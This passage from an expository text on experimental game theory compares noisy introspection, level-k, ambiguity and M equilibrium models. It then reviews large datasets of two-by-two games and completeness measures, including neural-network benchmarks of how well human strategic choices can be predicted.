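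Robert Rosenthal had doubted in 1981 that people rely on each other's rationality in this way. He proposed what is now called the centipede game, in which backward induction runs through a long series of moves. Randolph Beard and Richard Beil tested his doubt in a game with two moves in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (1994). In their main version, the first player could take $9.75 or let the second player decide. The second player's better choice gave the first player $10 and the second $5, and the worse one gave the first player $3 and the second $4.75. About two thirds of first players took the $9.75. To earn more on average by letting the second player decide, they would have needed to be 96% sure that the second player would make the better choice.

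### Reasoning about people who make mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players correctly anticipate each other's mistakes, which is hard to justify in a game people play once. *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (Goeree and Holt, 2004) drops this assumption. In the model, a player thinks about what the other will do, what the other thinks the player will do, and so on, with more noise at each step.

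The model has two parameters, a noise level μ and a multiplier t greater than 1. The player's own choice is a logit response with noise μ. The player expects the other player to respond with noise tμ, thinks the other player expects noise of t²μ, and so on. After enough steps the imagined choices are practically coin flips, so it doesn't matter where the reasoning starts.

Take the one-shot matching pennies game with the 320-cent prize, and let μ be 20 cents and t be 3. Four steps are enough to find Row's choice:

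1. At a noise level of 540 cents, Column chooses Left half the time.
2. With noise of 180, Row's response to that is 66% Up.
3. With noise of 60, Column's response to 66% Up is 45% Left. This is what Row expects Column to do.
4. With noise of 20, Row's response to 45% Left is 99% Up.

The same steps applied to Column predict Left 18% of the time. Row therefore expects Left more often (45%) than Column plays it, which cannot happen in an equilibrium with correct beliefs. The predictions are close to the observed 96% and 16%. Quantal response equilibrium could match these figures only if Row's choices were much less noisy than Column's. Allowing for mistaken beliefs removes most of the need for that difference in noise.

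But the same parameters do worse in the 44-cent game, where they predict 29% Up and 57% Left, compared with the observed 8% and 80%. Halving μ brings the predictions to 16% and 76%, but makes Column's predicted choices too precise in the 320-cent game. Goeree and Holt estimated both parameters from 37 other matrix games that people played once.

In the model, players in a symmetric two-by-two coordination game start by believing that the other player is about equally likely to choose either action, so the model predicts that most people choose the risk-dominant one. This prediction fits the two-effort version of the minimum-effort game, but in many stag hunts people start out more optimistic about what the other player will do.

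In principle, the model handles the trust game well because it accounts for how much the second player would lose by making a mistake. With a μ of 5 cents, the second player would almost never make the 60-cent mistake but would make the 2-cent mistake 40% of the time.

The model fits the Kreps game less well. With μ = 20 and t = 3, it predicts that 90% of Column players choose Safe and fewer than 1% choose Left. In fact, 24% chose Left, even though doing so was very costly.

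### Counting steps of reasoning

The *level-k* model explains those choices differently. A level-1 player best responds to someone who chooses at random, a level-2 player best responds to a level-1 player, and so on. The model has no noise in its simplest form, but players differ in how far they reason.

In the Kreps game, level-1 Row players choose Top and level-1 Column players choose Safe. At level 2, Row players choose Bottom, the best reply to Safe, and Column players choose Left, the best reply to Top. If about 70% of players are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, the model's predictions are very close to the original results for both Row and Column, except that it predicts no one will choose Middle, which a few Column players did. In the version with payoffs of 350 and 400, Row players at every level choose Bottom and Column players at every level choose Right, which is also close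 to what people did.

But the mixture of levels changes from game to game. In the 320-cent game, a level-1 Column player is indifferent between Left and Right, while a level-2 player chooses Right. Only 16% of Column players chose Left, so if indifferent players split evenly, at most about a third of Column players were at level 1.

The level-k model can also explain why the large x disrupts coordination. When x is 400, level-1 Row players choose Low because they think Column is equally likely to choose each option, including Secure. Level-2 Column players therefore choose Low too. In the minimum-effort game, the model predicts efforts of 164 and 116, close to the extremes that most people chose.

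The level-k model fails in the trust game. A level-1 first player chooses Safe in both versions because he expects the second player to choose at random, and so to punish half the time. A level-2 first player chooses Risky in both because he expects a level-1 second player, who never gives up even 2 cents to punish. The model therefore predicts that the size of the second player's mistake has no effect on the first player's choice, but in the experiment it had a large effect.

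In *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018) tested the model where it had looked most successful. In the basic game, a player receives the amount they ask for, between 11 and 20, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. Players appeared to use between zero and three steps of reasoning, as in earlier experiments. Goeree, Louis and Zhang then used these results to predict behaviour and beliefs in five games with a very similar structure. The models that predicted best, including noisy introspection, were those in which players expect others to make mistakes and know that others expect it too.

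### When the probabilities are unknown

Players may also treat a stranger's choice as *ambiguous*, meaning that they can't confidently assign probabilities to it. Eichberger and Kelsey (2011), in *Are the treasures of game theory ambiguous?*, apply this idea to the games in which players move at the same time. A player has a belief about the other's choice but doesn't fully trust it, and so also considers the best and worst that could happen. An action is worth

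δ × [α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff] + (1 − δ) × expected payoff,

where δ measures how ambiguous the situation is and α how optimistic the player is. Eichberger and Kelsey take the plausible range of both from a separate study of financial choices, in which the averages were close to one half. That makes their explanation harder to adjust after the fact than one whose parameters come from the same games.

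With both parameters at one half, an action is worth a quarter of its best payoff, a quarter of its worst and half its expected payoff. In the Kreps game, Safe is worth 30 to Column. Left is worth −25 even to a Column player who expects Top, and no belief makes Middle or Right worth as much as 30. Row expects Column to choose Safe, but values Top at 55 and Bottom at 27.5 because Top could pay 200. These values predict the majority choices, Top and Safe, even though that pair can't be a Nash equilibrium. They don't explain why a quarter of Column players chose Left, unless people differ widely in how they respond to ambiguity.

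The same weights work well in the minimum-effort game, where they predict efforts of 170 when c is 0.1 and 110 when c is 0.9. They also predict the majority choices in the asymmetric matching pennies games, because Row gives extra weight to the 320-cent prize. A purely cautious player would not give it extra weight, so the theory depends on optimism as well as pessimism.

It is less successful with the secure option. At these weights, coordinating on High is still an equilibrium when x = 400. Row's advantage from choosing High shrinks from 112.5 to 35 cents, but it disappears only if both parameters are somewhat higher, such as 0.6.

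Eichberger and Kelsey leave out the trust game, and their formula wouldn't explain it without a further assumption. Under the formula, even a first player who expects Agree values Risky at only 72.5, because the worst payoff is 20, so they should choose Safe in both versions. To explain why most people took the risk when Punish cost 60 cents, we would have to assume that expensive mistakes make the other player's choice less ambiguous. That assumption is sensible, but it brings back the idea that people judge others by the cost of their mistakes.

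### Noise in choices or in beliefs

Quantal response equilibrium assumes noise only in choices. In action sampling, the noise is in beliefs, because players respond exactly to an unreliable sample. Noisy introspection has noise in both. Researchers can rarely distinguish between these explanations using data on choices alone, because a player who acts on a mistaken belief can make the same choice as one who makes a mistake in acting on a correct belief.

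If noise affected only players' beliefs, nobody would ever choose a dominated action. The economist Evan Friedman developed an equilibrium theory of this kind, in which adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change the predictions. The trust game is a problem for this theory. The second player has already seen the first player's move, so there is nothing left to guess, yet three out of twelve second players chose the lower payoff for themselves. Either they made a mistake or they cared about the other player's payoff.

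To separate noise in choices from noise in beliefs, experimenters have to ask people what they believe. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, did this for a set of asymmetric matching pennies games with systematically varied payoffs. This variation let them trace how choices depend on stated beliefs, and how stated beliefs depend on the other side's actual choices. Both kinds of noise mattered. Beliefs were also biased, and the biases differed between the two roles even though everyone had seen the same games. Friedman and Ward think a player whose own payoffs are more asymmetric reasons more carefully about the other side.

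### Five games with the same best responses

Goeree and Louis (2021), in *M Equilibrium*, also asked for beliefs, in five matching pennies games.

| Game | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 10 | 10, 60 | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |
| 2 | 60, 10 | 10, 60 | 50, 20 | 20, 10 |
| 3 | 60, 50 | 10, 100 | 50, 20 | 20, 10 |
| 4 | 60, 50 | 10, 100 | 50, 60 | 20, 50 |
| 5 | 60, 50 | 50, 100 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 |

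Row's action comes first in the column headings. Row earns 10 more by matching Column. Column earns 50 more from B if Row chooses A, and 10 more from A if Row chooses B. The games differ only by constants that don't affect these comparisons, so in each game's Nash equilibrium Row chooses A one time in six and Column chooses it half the time. But the constants do change which action is safer. Row's actions are equally safe in Game 1, but B is safer in Game 2, where it pays 50 or 20 and A pays 60 or 10.

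Each session had 16 people, who played each game for eight rounds, with a different opponent each round. This is close to one-shot play, but it allows some learning because players saw their opponent's choice after each round.

To reward honest answers, Goeree and Louis had players mark the probability of A on a slider, and a computer picked two random points on it. The player won a prize if their mark was closer to what the opponent did than at least one of the random points. Someone who believes p and reports q wins with probability

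p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²],

which is highest at q = p. A player who thinks A has a 70% chance wins 79% of the time by reporting 70%, but only 70% of the time by reporting certainty. Risk aversion doesn't affect the best report, because the only outcomes are the prize and nothing.

Choices and beliefs differed significantly across the five games, and average beliefs were wrong in every game. Nash equilibrium, logit equilibrium and level-k each predict no change in behaviour across the five, so none of them can explain the differences.

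Game 5 is Game 1 with 40 added to every payoff. Beliefs in these two games did not differ significantly (p = 0.64), and the evidence for a difference in choices was weak (p = 0.09). Games 2, 3 and 4 add constants to only some cells, and beliefs in each of them differed clearly from those in Game 1. This suggests that people respond to how safe one action looks compared with the other, and much less to the general level of the payoffs.

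Players chose the best response to their own stated belief only 65% of the time (58% for Row players and 72% for Column players). Row could lose at most 10 from a wrong choice and Column up to 50, so the difference fits the idea that people make more mistakes when they have less to lose. If players reported the beliefs they acted on, noisy beliefs can't fully explain their choices, because they often failed to choose the best response to those beliefs.

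### Beliefs that are wrong without doing harm

*M equilibrium* is Goeree and Louis's attempt to describe such behaviour with as few assumptions as possible. It assumes that players choose one action more often than another if they believe it has a higher expected payoff. Their beliefs may be wrong, as long as they imply the same ranking of actions as the true frequencies. In the five games, B is better for Row whenever Column chooses A less than half the time. If Column chooses A 30% of the time and Row believes it is 45%, Row is still right that B is better.

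The theory predicts that, in these games, Column chooses A at most half the time and Row chooses it between one sixth and half the time. These ranges cover one sixth of all combinations of frequencies. The theory allows 42% of all combinations of beliefs, since it only requires Row to believe that Column is less likely to choose A than B, and Column to believe that Row chooses A more than one time in six. Average choices and average beliefs were within the predicted ranges in all five games.

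M equilibrium allows the same set of choices as regular quantal response equilibrium, apart from special cases. What's new is that people's choices can be in this set even if their beliefs are incorrect. That makes the noisy-choice theories more plausible, because they may predict well even though their assumption of correct beliefs is false. But the M equilibrium sets are identical for all five games, so the theory allows behaviour to change when constants are added but can't predict the direction of the change.

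M equilibrium and the logit form differ more with three actions. In one game that Goeree and Louis designed to show this difference, 62% of choices fell in a region that contains no logit equilibrium.

All of this depends on how well stated beliefs measure real ones. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson found that rewards of this kind can distort reports when experimenters explain the odds in detail, but that people report accurately without the explanation. Goeree and Louis gave no detailed odds. People may also be unsure of their beliefs and might easily have reported something else a moment later. Goeree and Louis note that the same person often states different beliefs about the same game, and Irenaeus Wolff and Dominik Bauer have studied this uncertainty as a reason why choices match stated beliefs so poorly.

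## Prediction across large sets of two-by-two games

Goeree and Holt set out to find games in which Nash equilibrium fails. A single such game can show that a theory is false, but not how often it fails or how much caution matters in a game nobody chose for its effect. The games that test caution are also unusual. If someone fills in the eight payoffs of a two-by-two game at random, each player has a dominant action half the time. Neither player has one in only a quarter of such games. Half of these resemble matching pennies, and the other half have two strict equilibria.

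Drawing payoffs at random keeps researchers from choosing games that suit an argument. They can then ask how well a theory predicts on average, which is a more useful question once everyone agrees that no theory is exactly right.

### Forty games drawn at random

In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) generated constant-sum games at random. They had noticed that equilibrium predicted much better in some earlier experimenters' games than in others'. For each cell, they drew a random number from 0 to 100 as the first player's percentage chance of winning 4 cents, and the second player's chance was the remainder. They kept only games with a completely mixed equilibrium.

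Each pair of subjects played one game for 500 rounds. Each of 30 games had one pair of players, and each of another ten had nine pairs. The researchers fitted each theory's parameters to the 30 games and used those parameters to predict play in the other ten.

To make the errors easier to interpret, they used a measure they call the *equivalent number of observations*, which is the number of pairs one would have to watch before their average behaviour predicted a new pair as well as the theory does. It equals S²/(M − S²), where S² is the variance between people in the same game and role, and M is the theory's mean squared error.

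| Theory | All 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Impulse balance, losses counted double | 5.3 | 3.4 | 28.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |

Observing a single pair of players was more informative than equilibrium until late in the session. Impulse balance did far better, especially for experienced players. When Erev and colleagues estimated its weight on losses from the data, they got 1.5 instead of 2, but the predictions hardly improved. The large scores in the table are sensitive to small changes in error because they come from dividing by a very small difference. Raising the squared error of reinforcement learning in the first 100 rounds from 0.0329 to 0.0335 would cut its score from 37 to 22.

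In the equilibrium of a constant-sum game, a player chooses the safe action more often than the risky one. To get the same average against both of the other player's actions, the player has to use each action in inverse proportion to its spread, the gap between its two payoffs. In one of the games tested, the first player's chance of winning was 63% or 8% with A and 1% or 17% with B. The spreads are 55 and 16, so in equilibrium the player chooses B, the safe action, 55 times in 71, or 77% of the time. People in this role chose it 42% of the time. That was sensible, because their opponents chose A more often than they would in equilibrium, and as a result the risky action won about 20% of the time and the safe one 13%.

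Across the ten games and both roles, the equilibrium probability of the safe action averages 72%. Erev and colleagues found that people chose it 61% of the time on average, and less often than in equilibrium in 16 of the 20 cases. Every payoff was a chance of winning the same 4 cents, so in theory risk aversion had no effect. The lower rate of safe choices is what one would expect if errors pull behaviour towards an even split.

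### How much is there to explain?

A theory that mispredicts half of all choices may be poor, or it may be nearly as good as any theory could be, because people facing the same matrix make different choices. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate the two possibilities by comparing a theory with both a naive guess and the best prediction that the payoffs allow. The *completeness* of a theory is

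(naive error − theory's error) ÷ (naive error − best achievable error).

They applied it to 359 games in which each player has three actions, none of which is dominated by another. Random guessing gets about 66% of choices wrong, and the level-k type of theory they tested gets 49% wrong. To estimate the best achievable error, they used a lookup table that predicts whatever most other people chose in the same game, which gets 41% wrong. The theory's completeness is therefore (66 − 49)/(66 − 41) = 17/25, or 68%.

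Completeness depends on which games are in the set. In a set of games where one action is much better than the rest against a random opponent, the same theory mispredicts 28% of choices and the table mispredicts 27%, so completeness rises to 97%. A researcher could make almost any sensible theory look complete by choosing easy games.

A high score also means little if a theory can fit any data, as Haile and colleagues objected about the general form of quantal response equilibrium. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore propose a second measure, *restrictiveness*, which is how badly a theory fits artificially generated data on average. The best theories are restrictive but still fit real behaviour well.

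### Using an algorithm to find a theory's mistakes

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, used machine learning to look for patterns that existing theories miss. Their games have three actions per player, but their findings directly concern safe choices. They first tried to predict the most common choice in each of 86 games from earlier laboratory experiments. Level-1 reasoning, the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random, was right in 72% of games. Picking at random among the actions that belong to a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium was right in 42%, compared with 33% for guessing among all three actions.

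They then trained decision trees, which sort games by a series of yes-or-no questions about their payoffs. The trees were right in 77% of games, including 14 that level-1 reasoning got wrong. In each of those 14 games, people had preferred an action whose payoffs were slightly lower on average but varied less.

In one such game from Fudenberg and Liang, the safe action yields 45, 50 or 21, and the level-1 action yields 40, 100 or 0. The level-1 action has the higher average payoff, about 47 compared with 39, but 81% of people chose the safe action and only 13% chose the level-1 action.

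Fudenberg and Liang therefore gave the level-1 player a concave utility function. The function's one extra parameter raised accuracy from 72% to 79%, slightly above that of the trees, and completeness from 58% to 69%. The best fit corresponds to an r of about 0.38, close to the 0.43 that Goeree and colleagues estimated in matching pennies. In 200 new games with random payoffs, the parameter raised accuracy from 87% to 92%, with an r of 0.59.

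The gain is real but small, about six of the 86 laboratory games and ten of the 200 random ones. It also isn't clear that the parameter measures risk aversion. In the example, the safe action is the best reply to itself, and it earned 42 on average against people's actual choices, compared with 38 for the level-1 action. Someone who expected others to avoid the gamble could therefore choose the safe action without disliking risk. The level-1 model can't represent that reasoning because its players always expect a random opponent, so the gain attributed to risk aversion may come from better beliefs about what others will do.

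Random games were too easy to reveal much more. Fudenberg and Liang therefore trained an algorithm to predict how often people would choose the action favoured by their improved model. They generated random games and kept only those where the predicted frequency was at most one half, until they had 200. When people played these games, the model predicted the most common choice in only about 40% of them.

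A rule based on payoff dominance was right 65% of the time. It picks the pure-strategy equilibrium that gives both players more than any other pure-strategy equilibrium, and guesses if there isn't one. Over all 486 games, the rule was right in 115 where the risk-averse level-1 model was wrong, and the reverse was true in 175. As in stag hunts, neither is enough on its own, though both failed in only 41 games.

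### Ninety thousand choices

The largest data set so far, from Zhu, Peterson and colleagues' *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), consists entirely of two-by-two games. They generated 1,208 matrices with whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50, and they count 2,416 games because people could play either side of each matrix. They left out every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies, and reduced the share of games with a dominant action.

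In December 2023, 4,673 Americans recruited online each played 20 of these games, with a new partner each time and no feedback until the end. They made 93,460 choices, or about 39 per game.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action from the eight payoffs alone, and tested it on games left out of the training data. The network has no built-in concept of best response or equilibrium. They use its accuracy to estimate how much of the behaviour can be predicted from the matrix, and measure every theory's completeness against that estimate.

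The next table shows the results, including error figures from a 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and observed shares.

| Model | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Level-1 with noise | 0.0255 | 77.5% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion | 0.0251 | 78% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 0.0218 | 82% |
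| Level-2 with noise, noisier opponents and risk aversion | 0.0182 | 86% |
| The same, with both noise levels depending on the game | 0.0109 | 96% |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 100% |

For level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion, the calculation is (0.0875 − 0.0218)/(0.0875 − 0.0073), or 82%. That is a good result for a model whose players ignore the other side's payoffs. Its typical error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 30 for always predicting an even split and 9 for the network.

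Nash equilibrium scores 22%, which overstates its accuracy. Its squared error of 0.1625 is almost twice that of predicting 50% every time, because it often predicts that everyone will choose an action that many people avoid. Its completeness would be negative if measured by squared error, so Zhu and colleagues scored it only by how well its predictions correlate with behaviour.

A better network might predict choices more accurately than this one, but there can't be much room for improvement. With 39 people per game, chance alone produces a squared error of roughly 0.004, even when the prediction is the true probability of every choice.

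Adding risk aversion again helps modestly, raising completeness by 4.5 percentage points for level-1 reasoning and 1.5 points for quantal response equilibrium. The level-1 gain grows to 8.5 points when the amount of noise can vary from game to game. Most of the predictable variation arises because people tend to choose the action with the higher average payoff across the opponent's two actions, and do so more reliably when the difference is large.

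In a stag hunt, level-1 reasoning picks the risk-dominant action. But most games in the set are not stag hunts, so the success of level-1 reasoning across the set doesn't show that risk dominance predicts first choices in stag hunts.

### When people make more mistakes

Letting the noise depend on the game closes most of the gap between the theories and the network. In the level-2 model, Zhu and colleagues used a second network to set each player's own noise and a third to set the noise players expect from others. Their average estimates imply that people treat opponents as more than eight times as noisy as themselves. Goeree and Holt's noisy introspection model also assumes that people treat opponents as noisier than themselves.

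Variation in a player's own noise seems to matter most. Completeness was 86% when neither the player's own noise nor the noise expected of others could vary. It rose to 94% when only the player's own noise could vary, and fell to 74% when only the expected noise of others could. A more flexible model should be able to do at least as well as a simpler one, so the low figure probably reflects the difficulty of training the network more than how people behave.

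To find out which matrices make choices noisier, Zhu and colleagues related the estimated noise to a list of features. People were less noisy in games with an equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoff. They were noisier when:

- reaching an equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning about the other player;
- their own payoff from each action varies more with what the other player does;
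- their highest possible payoff is larger, or exceeds the other player's by more;
- each action is much better than the other in one column, so that the comparison involves a difficult trade-off.

The researchers measure the trade-off with *excess dissimilarity*, which is half the sum of the payoff differences in the two columns, minus the difference between the two actions' average payoffs. In one of their games, A pays 17 or 30 and B pays 34 or 15. The differences are 17 and 15, and the averages are 23.5 and 24.5, so excess dissimilarity is 16 − 1 = 15. In a two-by-two game without a dominant action, excess dissimilarity equals the smaller of the two losses from a wrong guess. It is 1 in the 9-8-7 stag hunt and zero whenever one action dominates.

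This complicates the idea that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. A larger gap in average payoff does make choices more accurate, but the same gap has less effect when a wrong guess could be expensive in either direction, because people then have more trouble seeing which action is better. The link between noise and the highest payoff also fits the Caltech games, where quadrupling the stakes did not make choices noticeably more precise.

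Zhu and colleagues combined the features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with another 1,008 people. In games with a higher index, people took longer to choose and were less sure they had chosen well. But the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, and the features explain about a third of the variation in estimated noise. Two of the features, the player's highest payoff and the asymmetry between the players, had the opposite effect to what the researchers expected.

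The noise in the model may partly reflect people's attraction to an outcome that is best for everyone. With random payoffs, the action that offers a player's highest payoff also has the higher average five times in six, so people drawn to such an outcome will usually seem to choose the higher average with unusual precision. In the 9-8-7 stag hunt, however, Stag offers the best outcome while Hare has the higher average. Less noise would then mean more Hare, whereas an attraction to the best joint outcome would mean more Stag. An index that predicts well over thousands of games can get such a case wrong because it doesn't identify the motive.

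### What these samples leave out

The stakes in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues were tiny. Each point was worth a cent, and only one of a person's 20 games counted towards the bonus. In the game where A pays 17 or 30, a wrong guess therefore lowered expected earnings by less than a cent. People also had only about half a minute per game, including time for instructions. Such conditions probably produce more careless choices than a laboratory session. The results may also understate caution, since Holt and Laury found that risk aversion rises with real stakes.

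Recruiting people online seems to matter less than the choice of games. When Fudenberg and Liang gave the old laboratory games to online workers, level-1 reasoning predicted the most common choice in 68% of games, close to the 72% for the original subjects. The games themselves therefore explain at least part of why level-1 reasoning predicted much better in random games.

The restriction to one-shot play is more serious, because the successful models describe what people do before they have learned anything about others, and stag hunt groups often ended far from where they began. Of the three large samples, only Erev and colleagues' tracked learning, and it contained only constant-sum games whose payoffs were chances of winning. None of the three included repeated matching pennies games with money payoffs that don't sum to a constant, like the safe and risky game of Goeree and colleagues.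 The evidence on those games still comes from matrices that researchers designed by hand.
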